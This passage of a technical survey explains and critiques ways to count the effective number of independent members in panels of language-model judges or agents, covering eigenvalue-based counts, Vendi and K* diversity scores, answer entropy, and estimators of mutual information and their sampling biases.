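The copies both learned from and misled one another. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, a copy with a wrong answer switched 79% of the time when the majority was right, and one with a right answer switched 24% of the time when the majority was wrong. On the exam questions, these rates were 89% and 60%.

Debate had less room to reduce independence on multiple-choice questions, because the copies' correctness was already almost perfectly correlated before any exchange. After debate, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.92 on the exam and 0.91 on graduate science. Unrelated answers lowered them most, to 0.79 and 0.66, but this does not indicate a better panel, because the drop probably came from some copies changing their answers at random.

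Bertalanič and Fortuna model the convergence by assuming that an agent in the minority adopts the majority answer with probability s each time it reads another agent that gives that answer. If each agent reads k others in each of τ rounds, and most already agree, the remaining disagreement is about (1 − s)^(kτ) times the original. This depends only on kτ, so reading four agents per round for three rounds should have the same effect as reading two per round for six. In teams of ten agents working on arithmetic, the agreement rates for these two schedules were within about 0.03 of each other. The model fitted single-round schedules less well.

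In the main debates, every agent read all the others, so k grew with the team. Under the model, larger teams should then converge further and their correlation should rise, which may be why the formula failed for mixed teams. On the exam questions, the fitted c of 0.54 implies an effective size of 1.80 at thirty agents, but the observed size was 1.34, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. The fit could not capture a correlation that rises with team size, because that requires a negative β and the fitting procedure allowed only values from 0 to 1. Mixing models still helped, since thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective size of 1.12, but the gain was much smaller than the fitted ceiling of 1.86 suggests.

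## Counts from eigenvalues, entropy and output diversity

The variance-based count uses only the mean correlation between members, so a panel with a few near-copies can get the same count as one with moderate correlation throughout. Several other counts use the eigenvalues of the whole correlation table. The same arithmetic works on any table of similarities, including similarities between the members' answers, so researchers also use these counts when they have no answer key.

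### Eigenvalues of a correlation matrix

A correlation matrix has one row and one column for each member. Each cell holds the correlation between two members' errors, with 1s on the diagonal. If two members' errors correlate at 0.6 and each member's errors are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of the errors divided by √2 has a variance of 1.6, and their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.4. The sum reflects how the members err together, and the difference reflects how their errors differ. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, and their variances after dividing by √2 are the eigenvalues of the matrix.

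A set of k members has k such combinations. The first has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later one has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to k. They all equal 1 if the members' errors are uncorrelated. If the members are identical, the first eigenvalue is k and the rest are 0.

Dividing each eigenvalue by k gives its share p of the total variance. Three counts summarise how evenly the variance is shared out:

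- k over the largest eigenvalue, which is 1 divided by the largest share;
- the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares;
- the entropy count, which is e raised to the power of the shares' entropy in nats.

Each count equals k when the members are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. For the two members above, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the counts are 1.25, 1.47 and 1.65.

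Climate statisticians have long used the participation ratio. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, credit it to two 1969 papers, one by Bagrov and one by TerMegreditchian. Values at neighbouring points on a weather map rise and fall together, so a map with 672 grid points contains far fewer than 672 independent readings. In the 1999 paper's air pressure data, which covered 48 winters, the ten leading patterns accounted for about 68% of the variance.

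Their count matches the mean and variance of the total squared deviation over the whole map, which varies from day to day. If the patterns are normally distributed with variances λ, this total has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². For n independent normal variables of variance a, the corresponding values are na and 2na². Matching both gives n = (Σλ)²/Σλ², the participation ratio. This is an effective number in the sense used so far, but it matches how much a sum of squares fluctuates, which a panel's user doesn't usually want to know. Error indicators also aren't normally distributed. If every member errs on half the items, each squared deviation is always 0.25 and the total doesn't fluctuate.

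### Nine copies and one independent model

If a panel consists of nine identical models and a tenth that is equally accurate but errs independently of them, the correlation matrix of their errors has eigenvalues of 9, 1 and eight zeros. For comparison, the right-hand column gives the counts for a panel of nine with a correlation of 0.391 between every pair of models' errors, which is the mean for Kohli's judges.

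| Count | Nine copies and one independent model | Nine members, all correlated at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| k over the largest eigenvalue | 1.11 | 2.18 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 4.05 |
| Entropy count | 1.38 | 6.14 |
| Variance-based count, equal weights | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Variance-based count, best weights | 2.00 | 2.18 |

The largest eigenvalue corresponds to the combination of members whose error varies most. In the first panel, that combination puts all its weight on the copies. An equal-weight average is one of the combinations considered, so k divided by the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the variance-based count. The two counts are equal whenever every member has the same average correlation with the others.

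This is the count that Kohli used to check whether the judges' correlations were roughly equal. The largest eigenvalue was 4.17, which gives the 2.16 reported earlier, close to the variance-based count of 2.18. But two equal-sized families with correlations of 0.6 within and 0.2 between them would also give two identical counts. The match shows only that no judge is much closer to the rest of the panel than the others are. (Kohli refers to Bretherton and colleagues for this count, although their eigenvalue formula is the participation ratio.)

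The variance-based count is k² divided by the sum of all the cells in the correlation matrix, and the participation ratio is k² divided by the sum of their squares. The two are equal for the copies only because every cell in that matrix is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing. Squaring shrinks values between 0 and 1, which makes the participation ratio larger. For the real panel, the mean and spread of Kohli's 36 correlations imply a participation ratio of about 3.9, nearly twice the variance-based count from the same data. Squaring also discards the sign of a correlation. If two members' errors correlate at −0.5, they partly cancel out and the variance-based count is 4, but the participation ratio is 1.6.

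Better weights would help the first panel. If the independent model gets half the weight and the copies share the other half, the panel's error is the average of two independent errors, so the count is 2. With yes/no votes this gain disappears, because two equally accurate voters tie when they disagree. In the second panel all members are interchangeable, so equal weights are already the best. The participation ratio and the entropy count are therefore lower than the count a good average could achieve in the first panel, and far higher in the second.

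These counts are wrong because they measure how many separate ways the errors vary, whereas the error of an average comes mainly from the error its members share. Li and colleagues also point out that the squared error of an average depends on how large the members' errors are and how closely the patterns of error line up with the averaging. The gap between these counts and the variance-based count grows as the panel gets larger. For 100 members that all correlate at 0.391, the variance-based count is 2.5, the participation ratio 6.2 and the entropy count 31. Each new member adds a small eigenvalue, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes that entropy gives small eigenvalues more influence than the sum of squares used in the participation ratio does.

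Small samples bias the participation ratio downward. Unrelated members show some correlation by chance, and because the ratio squares correlations, negative ones count as overlap just as positive ones do. Bretherton and colleagues calculate that with 100 observations, a true value of 20 would be estimated as 16.7 on average. The variance-based count is biased much less because it uses the mean correlation, where positive and negative chance correlations tend to cancel.

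### From species to the Vendi score

Ecologists use the same formulas to count species. A forest where 90% of the trees are oaks and 10% are beeches has two species, but its entropy count is 1.38, the same as for the panel of copies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) places all these counts in one family, set by a number called the order. A higher order gives more weight to the largest shares, which lowers the count. Order 1 gives the entropy count, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and infinite order gives 1 divided by the largest share.

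Order 0 counts the shares that aren't zero. For the copies it gives 2, the same as the count for the best weights, but it's too fragile to rely on. If the copies' errors correlated at 0.99 instead of 1, order 0 would rise to 10, while the count for the best weights would rise only to 2.01.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure of the diversity of data that extends the entropy count to things that don't fall into neat species. The user chooses a function that scores how similar any two objects are. It must give a score of 1 for an object and itself, and the resulting table of similarities must have no negative eigenvalues. The Vendi score is the entropy count of that table. If the objects are models and the similarity is the correlation of their errors, the score is the entropy count from the table above. If the similarity compares the models' texts, the score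 measures the variety of those texts. Friedman and Dieng say users should pair the score with a separate measure of quality.

The choice of similarity measure can change the count a good deal. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) counts the distinct designs among 73 websites. The order-2 Vendi score was 12.0 for whole pages and 16.3 for only the top of each page. Sorting the sites into six types, and counting separately any that fitted none, gave 6.0.

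The study also avoids the ordinary bootstrap, because drawing objects with replacement creates duplicates and lowers the count. Resampling the models on a panel instead of the items would have the same effect. For nine fully independent models, it would reduce the participation ratio to about five.

### K*, a count from texts

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents. Its measure, K*, requires no answer key and is calculated for each question as follows.

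1. Collect the full text of every agent's answer, including its reasoning.
2. Pass each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The main embedding model in the study produces 4,096 numbers per text.
3. Treat each list as an arrow in space and rescale it to length 1.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of arrows. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.
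5. Put the cosines in a table, divide by the number of texts and find the eigenvalues.
6. Raise 2 to the power of the eigenvalues' entropy in bits.

K* is therefore the Vendi score computed with cosine similarity. It is 1.22 for two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 1.75 for two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each variable's average, but calculating K* does not. Answers to the same question share a subject and a vocabulary, so their embeddings point in broadly the same direction whatever the agents conclude. If a common topic accounted for 80% of the squared length of each of sixteen embeddings, and the remaining parts were unrelated to one another, K* would be only 2.7. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the average embedding first, because it otherwise dominates the eigenvalues. A K* of 1.5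 therefore can't be compared with a count of 1.5 based on errors.

Yang and colleagues motivate K* with a theory of "effective channels". Each channel independently has a probability α of revealing any given piece of the evidence that settles a question. After K channels, the expected uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)^K of its initial value. With α = 0.3 and four channels, this bound is 24%. The theory explains why returns diminish, but K depends on the true answer. K* is a substitute that users can calculate, though no theorem connects it to K.

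### Two diverse agents against sixteen alike

Yang and colleagues built teams of 2 to 16 agents from three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, logic, common sense, medicine and factual knowledge. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some teams used one model and one prompt throughout. Others gave each agent a persona, such as a careful logician, or mixed the three models, or did both. These are the voting results on ARC, a set of school science questions:

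| Team | Accuracy | K* | K* among correct answers | K* among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 81.3% | 1.201 | 1.183 | 1.173 |
| Personas only | 81.5% | 1.349 | 1.318 | 1.222 |
| Mixed models only | 83.8% | 1.245 | 1.223 | 1.161 |
| Both | 87.5% | 1.521 | 1.484 | 1.297 |

The most diverse teams were also the most accurate, but the two middle rows rank differently on K* and accuracy. Personas raised K* more than three times as much as mixing models did, but they added only 0.2 points of accuracy, while mixing added 2.5. A user who chose between the two by K* would therefore have picked the less useful change. In debate, personas raised K* by a similar amount while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%. The most likely reason is that a persona changes how a model writes more than it changes what the model gets wrong.

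The main result is that two agents with different models and personas did at least as well as sixteen identical ones, scoring 67.7% against 65.3% in voting and 67.9% against 65.5% in debate. If two agents vote and a coin flip settles their disagreements, their expected accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, however independent they are, so independence can't explain the higher voting score. The two diverse agents must have been more accurate individually, unless the tie-break used some further information.

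Other figures suggest that differences in individual accuracy matter a lot here. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, a single agent scored 50.8% and two agents from the mixed pool, without personas, scored 86.5%. Picking at random between the answers of two equally accurate agents could not produce that rise. In a supplementary test on formal logic, two copies of gpt-5-mini scored 0% by voting with the ordinary prompt and 35.7% with personas. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model's answers to the ordinary prompt were probably incomplete or unreadable, and the persona prompts probably fixed part of this problem.

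The score for sixteen identical agents is also an average over the three models, which makes the diverse agents look better by comparison. On formal logic, two diverse agents scored 48.4% by voting, better than sixteen copies of any one model. But in debate the two scored 38.9%, less than the 44.4% scored by sixteen copies of Mistral.

Across all the settings, the correlation between K* and accuracy was about 0.39. Team size and type explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, and adding K* raised this to 21%. The regression didn't control for benchmark, so some of the association may reflect differences between benchmarks. If arithmetic questions were easier for these models and also produced more varied working, K* would predict accuracy even if diversity made no difference within any benchmark.

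Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with a second embedding model. The two models ranked the settings similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, but K* from the second model correlated with accuracy at only 0.23. The rankings compared team sizes and voting against debate, always within a single type of team, so they don't show whether personas would add more diversity than mixed models under both embedding models. A panel designer would want to make that sort of comparison.

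### Correct answers reached in different ways

To find out which kind of diversity matters, Yang and colleagues calculated K* separately for agents with correct answers and agents with wrong ones. The diversity of correct answers was a better predictor. Adding it to the regression instead of K* raised the explained variation to 39%, and also adding the diversity of wrong answers raised it only to 40%. The most accurate teams tended to have more diversity among their correct answers than among their wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams benefit when agents reach the right answer by different routes.

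That may be true, but the arithmetic of K* would produce much the same pattern anyway. At a fixed level of similarity, K* rises with the number of texts. If sixteen texts all have a cosine of 0.95 with one another and twelve of them reach the right answer, K* is 1.34 for the twelve correct texts and 1.22 for the four wrong ones, although the two groups are equally varied. An accurate team has more correct texts, so K* among them will tend to be higher. Comparing equal numbers of correct and wrong texts would remove this effect. Separating correct texts from wrong ones also requires an answer key, so the split can't make K* work as a label-free measure.

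### Counting distinct answers

The simplest label-free count uses only final answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna take the share of a team that gives each answer, calculate the entropy H of these shares in bits, and use 2^H as the effective team size. If half of thirty agents answer 12 and half answer 15, the count is 2. This count is a Vendi score in which matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0. It needs no embedding model, so wording and style don't affect it, provided the program that extracts the answers treats "0.5" and "one half" as the same.

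But it still rises and falls for the wrong reasons. Here are four ways in which ten agents might answer an arithmetic question:

| Ten answers | 2^H |
|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 |
| Nine correct, one wrong | 1.38 |
| All wrong, with the same answer | 1.00 |
| All wrong, with ten different answers | 10.00 |

The second row has the same count as the panel of nine copies and one independent model, but its agents could be ten independent experts, one of whom made a mistake. The team with the largest count has no relevant knowledge.

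In one condition of Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents revised their answers after seeing replies to unrelated questions. For thirty copies of one model on graduate-level science, the count was 1.76 with unrelated replies, 1.29 when agents reconsidered their own answers and 1.15 when they debated. On arithmetic, unrelated replies gave a count of 6.4, compared with the 6.1 reported earlier for reconsideration, but a variance-based count of only about 1.4. The irrelevant text made the answers more varied without making the team's successes and failures much more independent.

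They call 2^H a heuristic count of independent voters and describe it as an upper bound, but the earlier example of a thousand coin-flippers shows that the true number can be higher.

### What output diversity measures

Choosing a better diversity measure wouldn't solve these problems. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures based on embeddings, including the Vendi score. It tested them on collections of 10,000 items built to differ in only one respect at a time: the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread across the groups, or how far apart the groups were. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives in all three respects. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best overall. These tests show whether a measure ranks collections correctly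 by diversity, but not that its value can be read as a number of independent sources, and they don't examine errors.

Measures of variety also tend to give higher scores to less accurate models, since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026; not the Kim who worked with Garg on correlated errors) reports an extreme case in "strict diversity", a measure that does use an answer key. Strict diversity is the share of items that two models don't both get right. Across trios of models on three benchmarks, its rank correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing the most diverse trio by this measure would almost amount to choosing the least accurate one.

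Kim also gives an exact formula for how much a vote of three gains over its best member: 1 − B − 3D + 2F. B is the best member's accuracy, F is how often all three members are wrong, and D is how often two members are wrong together, averaged over the three pairs. Variety of outputs isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it comes with a smaller D, and finding D requires knowing which answers are wrong.

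K* and 2^H can also miss error correlation, because they are calculated for each question and then averaged, while error correlation is a pattern across the whole set of questions. A panel could produce ten different arguments and ten different wrong answers on every hard question, and one shared right answer on every easy one. Its members' errors would be perfectly correlated, but its output diversity would be high on the questions where every member fails.

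These counts measure how varied a panel's outputs are. This is useful to someone who wants a range of ideas or drafts, and it can also reveal redundant votes. If one model's final answers match another's on every question, its vote duplicates the other's, whether those answers are right or wrong. Different answers do not establish independent judgement, however, since they can come from shared confusion just as easily. A low K* also does not establish that final answers match, because two long solutions can agree almost word for word until an error in the last line.

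## Mutual information and why it is hard to estimate

Two judges' scores can be closely linked and still have a correlation of zero. Suppose judge A gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and judge B gives a 2 whenever A does and a 3 otherwise. The correlation is zero, but A's score determines B's. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about B's score. Mutual information detects dependence of any form, because it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

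Total correlation does the same for a group. It is 1 bit for the earlier trio, in which every pair is independent but any two members' errors determine the third's. (This pattern is known as XOR, for "exclusive or".)

Neither quantity is an effective number. Mutual information has no sign, so it can't distinguish errors that coincide from errors that cancel out. If two models each err on half of all items, correlations of 0.4 and −0.4 both give 0.12 bits, although the variance-based count is 1.4 for the first and 3.3 for the second. Total correlation is also a poor guide to how accurate a panel's majority is. For the earlier common-failure panel, the total correlation of the errors is 1.27 bits and the majority is right on 87.3% of items. For the common-success panel, the figures are 1.39 bits and 71.7%.

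One could turn total correlation into a count by dividing the joint entropy of the members' errors by the entropy of one member's errors. This count is nine for nine independent members and one for nine copies. It is 7.6 and 7.4 for the two panels, which both have a variance-based count of 2.9.

### What a new member adds

Mutual information is more directly useful for measuring how much a panel's votes reveal about the true answer, and how much another vote would add. For yes/no items, the formula from Turkmen and colleagues can be written as

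information added = I(vote; truth) − I(vote; earlier votes) + I(error; earlier errors),

where I stands for mutual information. It follows in three steps.

1. What the new vote adds about the truth is its mutual information with the truth and the earlier votes taken together, minus its mutual information with the earlier votes alone.
2. The first of these amounts equals the vote's information about the truth plus whatever it shares with the earlier votes once the truth is known.
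3. Once the truth is known, a yes/no vote reveals whether the member erred, and the error reveals the vote. What the votes still share is therefore what the errors share, provided the errors don't depend on which answer is correct.

Two members' votes can overlap because both track the truth or because their errors are related. The second term subtracts all of this overlap. The third term has a plus sign because it adds back the part that comes from related errors, which doesn't repeat anything about the truth. Related errors usually do harm on balance, even though the plus sign seems to count in their favour.

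The table below shows three possible partners for a model that is right 70% of the time, with yes and no equally common. The first two partners are as accurate as the model. The first errs independently of it, while the second's errors correlate with the model's at 0.43, as in the first section's table. The third partner is right only half the time. It is wrong on every item the model gets wrong and on another 20% of all items.

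| Bits | Independent partner | Correlated partner | Partner right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the truth | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Overlap with the first vote | −0.019 | −0.205 | −0.278 |
| Dependence between errors | +0.000 | +0.127 | +0.396 |
| Information added | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.118 |

The third partner adds the most information, although its votes alone carry no information about the right answer. The first model is always right when the two disagree, which happens on 20% of items, and right only 62.5% of the time when they agree. Following the first model every time is still the best strategy, so accuracy stays at 70%. A panel designer who maximises information may therefore learn more about which verdicts to trust without getting more of them right.

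If errors depend on the true answer, as they will for a model that tends to say yes, the formula needs a fourth term. Turkmen and colleagues avoid the issue in practice by directly estimating the information added.

Yang and colleagues derive a similar formula without the plus term, and conclude that earlier outputs can only reduce the information a new one adds. The term is absent because they hold the question fixed and assume that separately sampled outputs are independent given the question and its answer. Across a set of questions, some are harder than others, so errors are dependent and the formula needs the plus term.

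### Choosing members by information

Turkmen and colleagues use this measure to build panels one member at a time, always adding the model that contributes the most information. For their medical test, they turned each of 4,183 multiple-choice questions into two yes/no items, one proposing the correct answer and one proposing a wrong answer. They estimated the information from 80% of the items and measured errors on the other 20%, averaging over repeated random splits, three temperatures and two runs at each temperature.

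They compared the full criterion with one that leaves out the plus term, a common statistical approach called "maximum relevance, minimum redundancy". In one representative run, both started with GPT-5-chat, the most accurate model at 83%. The full criterion then added GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2, with accuracies of 76% to 82%. The one without the plus term added Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with accuracies of only 66% to 71%. The fifth member was Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 73%, in both cases.

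Without the plus term, the method penalises accurate models for agreeing, even when they agree because they are right. It therefore picked weak models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The full criterion reached 16.3% with five models, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

On general-knowledge questions, panels of six chosen with the full criterion had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for panels of the six most accurate models. The criterion without the plus term matched the full criterion at some larger panel sizes. On film reviews, where every model was at least 91% accurate and the errors overlapped heavily, the choice of members made little difference.

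These gains are consistent but small. A medical test split has about 1,670 items, so a gain of 0.7 percentage points is about 12 items, and the repeated splits all reuse the same questions. The best single model erred on about 16.9% of the medical items and 15.0% of the general-knowledge items, and pooling the most accurate models barely improved on those rates. The full criterion mostly chose strong models from different developers, so a simpler rule that does this directly might work about as well.

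The method also needs an answer key. Without one, a designer can measure only the overlap between votes, and selecting models on that term alone would favour any model that disagrees with the panel, including one that disagrees because it is wrong.

### Why counting overstates dependence

The obvious way to estimate mutual information, called the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each combination of answers occurs and use these frequencies in the formula in place of the true probabilities. In a finite sample, some combinations occur more often than their true probabilities predict and others never occur. This makes the joint distribution look less varied than it is, so the estimated joint entropy is too low. Each judge's estimated entropy is also too low, but by much less, because each judge has only a few possible answers. Estimates of mutual information and total correlation are therefore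 too high on average, even when the judges are independent.

The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/2N nats to each estimated entropy, where N is the number of items and m is the number of combinations that occur at least once. For two judges with three labels each and 1,000 items, it lowers the estimated mutual information by about 0.003 bits, so the bias hardly matters.

The problem is much worse for a whole panel. Nine judges choosing among three labels can produce 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of votes. If the judges are independent and use the labels equally often, their joint entropy is 9 × log₂ 3 = 14.26 bits. But with 1,000 items, the plug-in estimate of joint entropy can't exceed log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, which it reaches only if every item gets a different combination of votes. These independent judges would therefore seem to share at least 4.3 bits.

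| 1,000 items, independent judges | Possible combinations | Apparent dependence | After Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, three labels | 9 | 0.003 bits | about 0 |
| Nine judges, right or wrong (each wrong half the time) | 512 | 0.4 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Nine judges, three labels | 19,683 | 4.3 bits | 3.6 bits |

The correction fails in the last row because it assumes that most of the possible combinations have had a chance to occur. Without any correction, reducing the bias there to 0.1 bits would take about 140,000 items. Real judges often agree, so they produce far fewer combinations and the bias is smaller. But the size of the bias depends on how dependent the judges are, which is what the estimate is supposed to measure.

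The bootstrap can't be trusted here either. Resampling 1,000 items with replacement yields only about 632 different ones. If every item had its own combination of votes, the joint entropy estimate would fall by another 0.8 bits, and the judges would seem even more dependent.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, took several precautions against this bias. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a number without seeing the others', and learn only whether the total is above or below a hidden target. Riedl wanted to know whether agents carry information together that they don't carry separately. Each game has few rounds, so Riedl sorted the guesses into two bins and examined pairs and triplets of agents instead of all ten. Riedl also added half an imaginary observation to every cell of each table of counts, following the Jeffreys prior,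 and checked the results with the Miller–Madow correction.

The imaginary observations are suitable for small tables, such as the 16-cell table in Riedl's test of pairs, but would badly distort estimates from the full table of nine judges. They would add 9,841 imaginary items, spread evenly over all combinations, to the 1,000 real ones. Nine identical judges would then have an estimated total correlation of 0.7 bits, when the true value is 12.7.

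Guaranteed error margins are very wide even for two judges. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives an interval that holds for any distribution if the number of possible answers is known. For two yes/no judges and 1,000 items, the worst-case 95% interval is plus or minus 0.98 bits, although the true value must lie between 0 and 1. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 bits would take more than 250,000 items. The paper also gives a tighter interval that uses the observed frequencies.

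### Estimators that don't count

Counting doesn't work for continuous scores or for text, because almost every value occurs only once. Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances instead. The best known, KSG (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004), finds each item's nearest neighbours using both variables together, then counts how many items are at least that close on each variable alone. Many items will be close on one variable and far away on the other if the variables are independent, but few will be if they are strongly dependent. The method assumes that the data are spread fairly evenly within each small neighbourhood, which becomes unrealistic in many dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away.

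Other estimators train a neural network. In a contrastive estimator such as InfoNCE, the network is given one judge's text and K candidate texts from another judge, only one of which concerns the same item, and learns to pick out that one. The more accurately it does this, the more information the matching texts must share. But even perfect accuracy shows only that the first text narrows K possibilities to one, which takes ln K nats of information, so the estimate can't exceed ln K. With 128 candidates, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

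*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) compares estimators on normally distributed 128-dimensional variables, for which the true value is known. The networks trained on 128 samples at a time. MINE, another neural method, compares a network's scores for matched and mismatched pairs. The last column shows the paper's own proposal, which trains one model to predict the first variable alone and another to predict it from the second variable, then takes the difference between their prediction errors.

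| True value (nats) | Contrastive | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimate stops at its ceiling. The last method does well throughout, but McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to match the known answer as closely as possible, which nobody can do with real data.

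More recent tests have found no single best estimator. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested seven estimators on artificial data and on images paired so that the true value was known. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than contrastive methods and MINE, and needed much less computation. Contrastive methods worked well with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but their estimates couldn't reach high values. With one-dimensional variables, the contrastive estimator's average error was about 3 nats with 100 samples, 1.2 with 1,000 and 1.1 with 10,000, so more data helped little beyond 1,000 samples. Estimators based on diffusion models, the kind of network used to generate images, were best for high values and many dimensions, but they needed the most data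 and tended to overestimate without it.

Developers of new estimators have often tested them on much easier problems. *MIST* (2025), which introduces an estimator trained on examples, reports in its survey that the original KSG paper used pairs of correlated normal variables with 125 to 20,000 samples. Foresti and colleagues point out that estimating mutual information for normal variables is no harder than estimating correlation.

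Abdelaleem (2025) found in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that, with suitable checks and corrections, neural estimators were reliable for artificial data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, provided a few underlying factors accounted for all the dependence. Judges' texts might meet this condition if they share little beyond a topic and a verdict, but a user would have to test it.

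### A limit on guarantees

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is valid with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution, then for every distribution and any N of at least 50, it is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

A sample of 1,000 different texts could come from an endless supply of texts or from a fixed list of about 70 million, since a sample from either would probably contain no repeats. If the texts come from the list, one can share at most about 18 nats of information with another, which is the amount needed to identify an entry. A lower bound on mutual information that has to be reliable in both cases therefore can't be much higher than 18 nats.

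The theorem rules out large guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. It still allows accurate estimates without a guarantee, and guarantees that rely on assumptions. It matters for long texts, which can share hundreds of bits, but hardly matters for votes. For 1,000 items the limit on the guaranteed bound is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, while two judges choosing among three labels can share at most 1.58 bits, and a group of four judges can share at most 6.3 bits with the other five. Votes are difficult because of the number of possible combinations.

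### Free text

If judges write out their reasons, one option is to convert each text into an embedding and estimate the dependence between the embeddings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) point out in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that counting exact texts would miss paraphrases, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". They use a contrastive estimator on embeddings to measure how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. In two simple games where they could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them, so the ordering was mostly right. However, they note that a limited number of candidates can bias the values themselves.

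A simpler approach treats the embeddings as normally distributed, so that their total correlation depends only on the correlations between them. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* to measure redundancy among the parts of a written plan that organises a team of AI agents. Since every part of a plan concerns the same task, they first subtract each task's average embedding. Estimated total correlation fell over successive versions of the plans, from 4.84 to 3.63 nats with one embedding model and from 3.51 to 2.62 with another. Because the two estimates for the same initial texts differ by 1.3 nats, Lee and colleagues treat the figures as a proxy.

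Subtracting the average removes only part of a shared task's effect. The task could also affect how much the texts vary, or how one part varies with another. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), which uses the same method, states that the result is not an exact estimate of total correlation with the task held fixed.

The other option is to use a language model's probabilities. A reference model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability p to each token. The sum of −log p over the tokens measures how improbable the text is under that model. If placing judge A's text before judge B's lowers the sum for B's text, the reduction estimates the mutual information between the two texts.

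McAllester and Stratos did this with models trained for the purpose. They estimated that related news articles share 120 bits and that English sentences share 55 bits with their German translations. After they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, close to the correct value of zero.

An existing model can have a larger offset. Its surprise equals the text's true entropy plus a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities, so the estimate equals the true mutual information, plus the penalty without the first text, minus the penalty with it. Suppose a text has an entropy of 170 bits alone and 140 bits after the first text, but the reference model's surprise is 200 bits and 150 bits. The true mutual information is 30 bits and the estimate is 50. The extra 20 bits could arise because the model predicts the second text's style or format better after the first text. If the model's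 input doesn't include the question, the first text also provides information about the question, and any two answers to the same question will seem to share information.

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied pairs of models that brainstormed together before writing. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to estimate how much information each model's text shared with the text it wrote after brainstorming alone. The shared information was greater when the two models had more similar internal representations. An earlier study had chosen this reference model because its estimates were symmetric and never negative, as true mutual information must be. These checks are useful, but an estimate can pass both and still be too high. Potter and colleagues repeated the analysis with a related reference model, and again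 without pairs that included a Llama model, and the association remained. If every estimate were off by the same amount, the comparison between pairs would not change, but a number of independent judges calculated from those estimates could be wrong.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a summary reveals about its source document. Its estimate compares the summary's probability given that document with its average probability given each of N documents, and the paper proves that this estimate can't exceed ln N. With 20 medical histories, the ceiling is 3.0 nats. Summaries from the largest Qwen and Gemma models came close to that ceiling, which shows that they identify their patient among the 20, but not how much of the history they contain. Small models sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so the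 researchers mostly took the probabilities from a larger model of a different family. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias, although the trends were similar with other choices.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to use coarser answers. Merging two of the three labels, for example by recording only whether each judge sees a contradiction, reduces the number of possible combinations from 19,683 to 512. Merging labels separately for each judge can't increase the true mutual information between judges. The coarser answers may therefore hide dependence but can't create it, although sampling bias can still make it appear in the estimate. This remedy assumes that the discarded distinctions don't matter.

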